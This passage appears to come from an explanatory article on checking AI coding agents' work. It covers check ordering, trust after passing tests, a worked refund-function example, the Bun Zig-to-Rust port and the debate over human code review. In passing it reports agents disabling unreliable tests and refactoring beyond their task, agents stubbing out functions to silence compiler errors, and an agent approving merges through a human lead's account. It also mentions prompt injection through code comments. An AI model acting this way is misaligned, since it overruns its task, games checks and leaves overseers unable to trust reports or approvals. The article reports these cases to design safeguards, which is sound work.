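The order should also depend on how reliable each check is. A parser is almost never wrong when it rejects a file, so the agent can act on the result immediately. A model reviewer is less reliable. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. If a model reviewer ran first, the agent might rework correct code before anything had tested it.

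Safety sometimes overrides cost. The package check has to come before installation, and untrusted code needs a sandbox before its first run.

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for a linter whose rules are questions written by a language model. Each new rule first goes through 15 fixed checks that are free and take seconds. Later layers use a small local model or a more expensive one, and the last layer tries the rules on code from published papers. The rules were 97.7% accurate on their own test files, but only 62% of their findings in the published code were valid, a gap the cheap layers could not have revealed.

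### Feedback during the work and a fresh run at the end

An agent should be able to run the quick checks after every edit, while a mistake is still easy to fix. *Agentic Code Quality* (Osmani, 2026) recommends feedback throughout the work instead of a single review at the end.

But repeated attempts also give bad outputs more chances to pass. If a check accepts 11.4% of wrong patches and an agent submits five wrong ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.886^5, or about 45%, assuming the attempts are independent. The final run therefore needs some held-out tests.

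It also has to cover the exact version that will be merged or stored, because a late fix can break something that passed earlier. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a merge script at a financial software startup that read a summary status instead of the required check. The script recorded four merges as passing, but three had failed the test run and the fourth had no test run before the merge.

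Spotify uses both kinds of run for agents that change thousands of software components without direct supervision. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, the agent has one tool for checking its work, and the tool's inner workings are hidden from it. The tool chooses verifiers based on the files in the project, so a `pom.xml` file, for instance, activates the verifier for Maven, a Java build system. The verifiers format, build and test the code. Many return only the relevant error messages, or a very short message on success, which saves space in the agent's context window.

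The agent can call this tool at any time, and the surrounding program runs all relevant verifiers again before opening a pull request. If any verifier fails, the program doesn't open the pull request. After the verifiers run, a language model judges the change against the original prompt. Spotify added this judge because some agents did more than they were asked, such as refactoring other code or disabling unreliable tests.

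The judge rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent recovers in half of those, so about one session in eight ends with an unresolved rejection. Spotify hasn't formally evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many of these rejections are mistakes. The judge would probably accept the refund function, because the prompt asks for a $5 fee and the change subtracts 5.

### How much a pass should increase trust

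Let p be the share of outputs that are good before a check, a the rate at which good ones pass, and b the rate at which bad ones pass. A share pa of all outputs is good and passes, and a share (1 − p)b is bad and passes. The chance that an output is good after a pass is therefore

P(good | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The tests that GPT-5.6-sol wrote for SWEPatchTest pass good patches at a rate of a = 0.502 and bad patches at a rate of b = 0.114. If an agent writes 1,000 patches and half are good, 251 good patches and 57 bad ones pass, so a patch that passes has a 251/308, or about 81%, chance of being good. The other 249 good patches, about half of them, fail.

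The result depends heavily on how good the agent was to begin with:

| Share of good patches before the check | Chance that a patch is good after a pass |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 80% | 95% |

The two rates are averages over 619 tasks and serve only as an illustration. They varied between the benchmark's sources. Lu and colleagues report that the same model's tests accepted 79% of correct patches and rejected 83% of wrong ones on tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, but accepted 34% and rejected 97% on tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. A team can estimate its own rates by running its checks on old changes it knows were good or bad.

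### When a second check adds little

For a bad output, the chance of passing two checks is

P(both pass) = P(first passes) × P(second passes, given that the first passed).

If the two checks' errors are independent, the last factor is the second check's own rate. Two checks with b = 0.114 would then let through 0.114², or 1.3%, of bad patches. With a = 0.502 for both and half the patches good at the start, a patch that passed both would have a 95% chance of being good. However, only a quarter of the good patches would pass both.

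If the second check misses exactly the same faults as the first, the last factor is 1, so the second check adds no protection and 11.4% of bad patches still get through.

The refund function, the agent's test for it and the memory note all come from the same belief about dollars, so their consistency is not evidence that the belief is true.

Having a different model review the work can help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, found 56.7%. But that pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

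No choice of model helps if the missing information is outside the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted five bugs that were wrong only under an industry convention, and had four models review each function five times. In one function, the required fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft were swapped. Gemini caught the swap in every run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always presented the swapped values as the official rule. The four models missed a rule about medical codes in all 20 reviews.

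Tests based on the conventions caught all five bugs, although they had an unfair advantage because they targeted known faults. Stating the conventions in code comments is an easier remedy. The code had such comments in an earlier round, and Zietsman removed them because they gave the reviewers something to compare the code with. In the shop example, a comment such as "in cents" beside the payment field might be enough for a reviewer to notice the mistake.

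### The refund function and its note at each check

| Stage | Refund function | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Passes the parser, type checker and linter, because the payment and the fee are both whole numbers | Passes the format check, because no field is missing |
| Origin | Passes the package check, because it imports nothing | Passes the source check, because the receipt template is a reviewed file |
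| Existing work | Passes the old tests, because none of them calls it | Passes the conflict check, because the memory holds nothing about units |
| The agent's own evidence | Passes the agent's test that `refund_amount(40)` is 35 | Passes the citation check, because the receipt does show dollars |
| Model review without other files | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Comparison with a stored order | Fails, because `refund_amount(4000)` returns 3995 instead of 3500 | Fails, because the order shown as $40.00 is stored as 4000 |

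Only the last stage uses information that the agent's mistake hasn't affected. Running the function on a real order, either in a held-out test or by hand, would reveal the mistake.

Stricter versions of the earlier checks would help only a little. Mutation testing could change the fee from 5 to 6, and the agent's test would fail, so the test would look strong. If the shop declared a separate `Cents` type, the type checker would reject the function until the agent marked the result as cents, but it would accept both `Cents(paid - 5)` and `Cents(paid - 500)`. The type would at least remind the agent and any reviewer of the unit.

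A second agent writing tests in a new conversation could catch the fault if it looked at stored orders. But if the system had saved the note and loaded it into that conversation, the second agent might also expect 35 from 40. Sessions that check code should therefore not have access to notes from the session that wrote it.

Now suppose the held-out test catches the function, the agent changes the fee to 500, and the code is correct when it merges. Nobody connects the fault with the note, which the system has stored. Over the next months, other agents read it:

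- One has to send refunds above $200 to a manager. It writes `amount > 200`, so every refund above $2 goes to the manager.
- Another has to give customers a $10 credit after a late delivery. It credits 10 cents.
- A third finds `RETURN_FEE = 500`, takes it for a $500 fee and "corrects" it to 5.

If the test from the original repair is still in the suite, it stops the third change. The other two affect new code that may have no such test. Rechecking the note's citation doesn't help, because the receipt still shows dollars.

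When a check rejects code, the system should therefore quarantine the notes from the same session until someone finds the cause. In this example, the correct replacement note would be "The database stores whole cents; receipts show dollars", with citations to the order model and the receipt template.

### How the Bun team checked a million new lines

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and comes with tools for building and testing it. In May 2026, its developers moved 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how one engineer supervised up to 64 instances of Claude at a time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. The team used these checks:

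1. Before the agents translated any code, they wrote a guide to matching Zig patterns with Rust ones, and other agents reviewed it. They then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files.
2. For every file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults. The reviewers worked in separate contexts without the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong. Another agent applied the corrections.
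3. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed.
4. The agents then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on every platform. It made more than a million comparisons on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives figures. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped.
5. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review. It also added continuous fuzzing of every parser in Bun. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes.

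The team ran the model reviews before the compiler, the reverse of the cheapest order, because it was translating everything at once and most of the code couldn't compile until the rest existed. Slow commands would also have held up the other agents on the same machine. The whole port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, so this order suits few projects.

At the compiler stage, some agents made the errors disappear by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

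The most valuable check was probably the test suite. It is written in TypeScript and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the tests for the old program could also check the new one. The tests were also older than the port, so the agents' misunderstandings could not have influenced them. The refund function had no earlier version to supply tests like these.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, Bun's `assert` function runs the code inside its brackets in every build. The Rust equivalent the agents chose, `debug_assert!`, removes that code from release builds, which are the ones users receive. One such line contained a step needed to reload changed files, so reloading worked in the developers' debug builds but failed in release builds.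 A team should therefore run its final tests on the build it will ship.

### The dispute over human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. It gives three reasons. First, agents can serve every purpose of a review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge, at a lower cost. Second, requiring people to review agents' code gives false reassurance, because reviewers approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests. Third, reviewing already takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large companies, so it will hold up the rest of development as agents write more code.

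Data from Meta support the point about capacity. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the average size of a code change there grew by 106% in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases mean about three times as much code per developer.

Many projects have already stopped relying on people to review agents' code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only by agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. In a survey described in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written, and only 14% reported clear and consistently applied standards for such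 reviews. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review.

The case that agents can do the job is weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on SWE-bench scores, although METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Monperrus also describes agent reviews as deterministic, but in Zietsman's experiments one model caught the same bug in only two of five runs. Monperrus suggests dealing with shared blind spots by requiring several models to agree. That would not have caught the medical coding error, which all four models missed, and each added reviewer can reject more correct code.

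Agent reviewers are also open to attack, since a comment in the code can contain instructions for the model that reads it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem.

Agents do not yet contribute everything that people do in code review, either. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which more than 95% of agents' comments were about defects or code improvements. People also commented on testing, asked questions to understand the change and passed on knowledge.

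Human approval can be as empty as Monperrus claims, though. At the startup that Manji studied, the only valid approval for 71 of 263 merges in two weeks was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead. Manji, who is that lead, can't reconstruct which of those decisions a person made. A team that requires human approval should therefore give agents their own accounts and count only approvals from accounts that no agent can use.

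Two engineers at the startup told Manji that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic check had passed. Reviews added little when the engineers only read the change or confirmed results they already had. Two engineers are a tiny sample, but their experience fits the refund example, where a careful reader could approve all four lines even though trying one stored order would reveal the mistake within a minute.

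Monperrus would keep human oversight for high-risk changes, cases where a named person must be accountable, and changes that depend on requirements the agents can't access. This division is reasonable, but an agent may not detect that it is missing a requirement. The refund agent was confident about the dollars and would not have asked for help. The team therefore has to decide in advance which parts of the code need human oversight, instead of waiting for an agent to report uncertainty.

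Anthropic's practice lies between the two positions. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes review agents that run on nearly every pull request at the company but can't approve them. The agents raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team now combines automated checks and AI reviews with human approval that depends on the risk.

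### More checks for errors that do more harm

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes counting a change as finished only if it passes every gate for its type. If G is the set of required gates for change i, then

finished(i) = ∏ 1{g(i) = pass}, for all g in G.

Each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, so a single failure makes the product 0. A documentation edit may need only a few gates, while a database migration or a change to payments needs many more.

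The trust formula helps to decide how many checks are enough. By the break-even rule used for uncertain memory entries, merging a patch that is 81% likely to be good is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad patch is less than about 4.4 times the benefit of a good one. At 95%, the limit is about 19 times. The harm from a colour-scheme fault may fall below both limits, but the harm from a fault that loses customers' money probably exceeds both.

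The cost of an error depends on how much harm it does each time, how often the output is used and how long the error goes unnoticed. The refund function loses $4.95 per return. At 300 returns a month, it loses $2,970 if nobody notices for two months. It also matters whether the team can undo the damage, since reverting the code doesn't bring back money that customers have already received.

| Type of output | Examples | Checks before reuse |
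|---|---|---|
| Little harm, one task | A script to run once; a temporary note | Parsing and a trial run; an early expiry date for the note |
| Wasted time, several tasks | A helper for tests; a note about the test setup | Type checker, linter and full test suite; evidence for the note |
| Errors in many tasks | A shared function; a procedure that many agents load | Also tests from a fresh session, held-out tests and model review; a sandbox run for the procedure |
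| Lost money or data, or access for the wrong people | Payments, permissions and migrations; notes about units or bank details | Also a comparison with an authoritative source, approval by a named person and a gradual release |

The refund function clearly belongs in the last row. A note should go through the checks required for the most dangerous task that could use it. Any later task that handles money may read the note about dollars, so a gate should not treat it like a note about the test setup, even though it is only four words long and changes nothing by itself.

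A gradual release limits the damage from faults that get past every check. The shop could hold the first 20 refunds until an employee compares each with its receipt. The first refund would be $39.95 where the employee expects $35. The shop could then correct the function and the note before any customer received the wrong amount.
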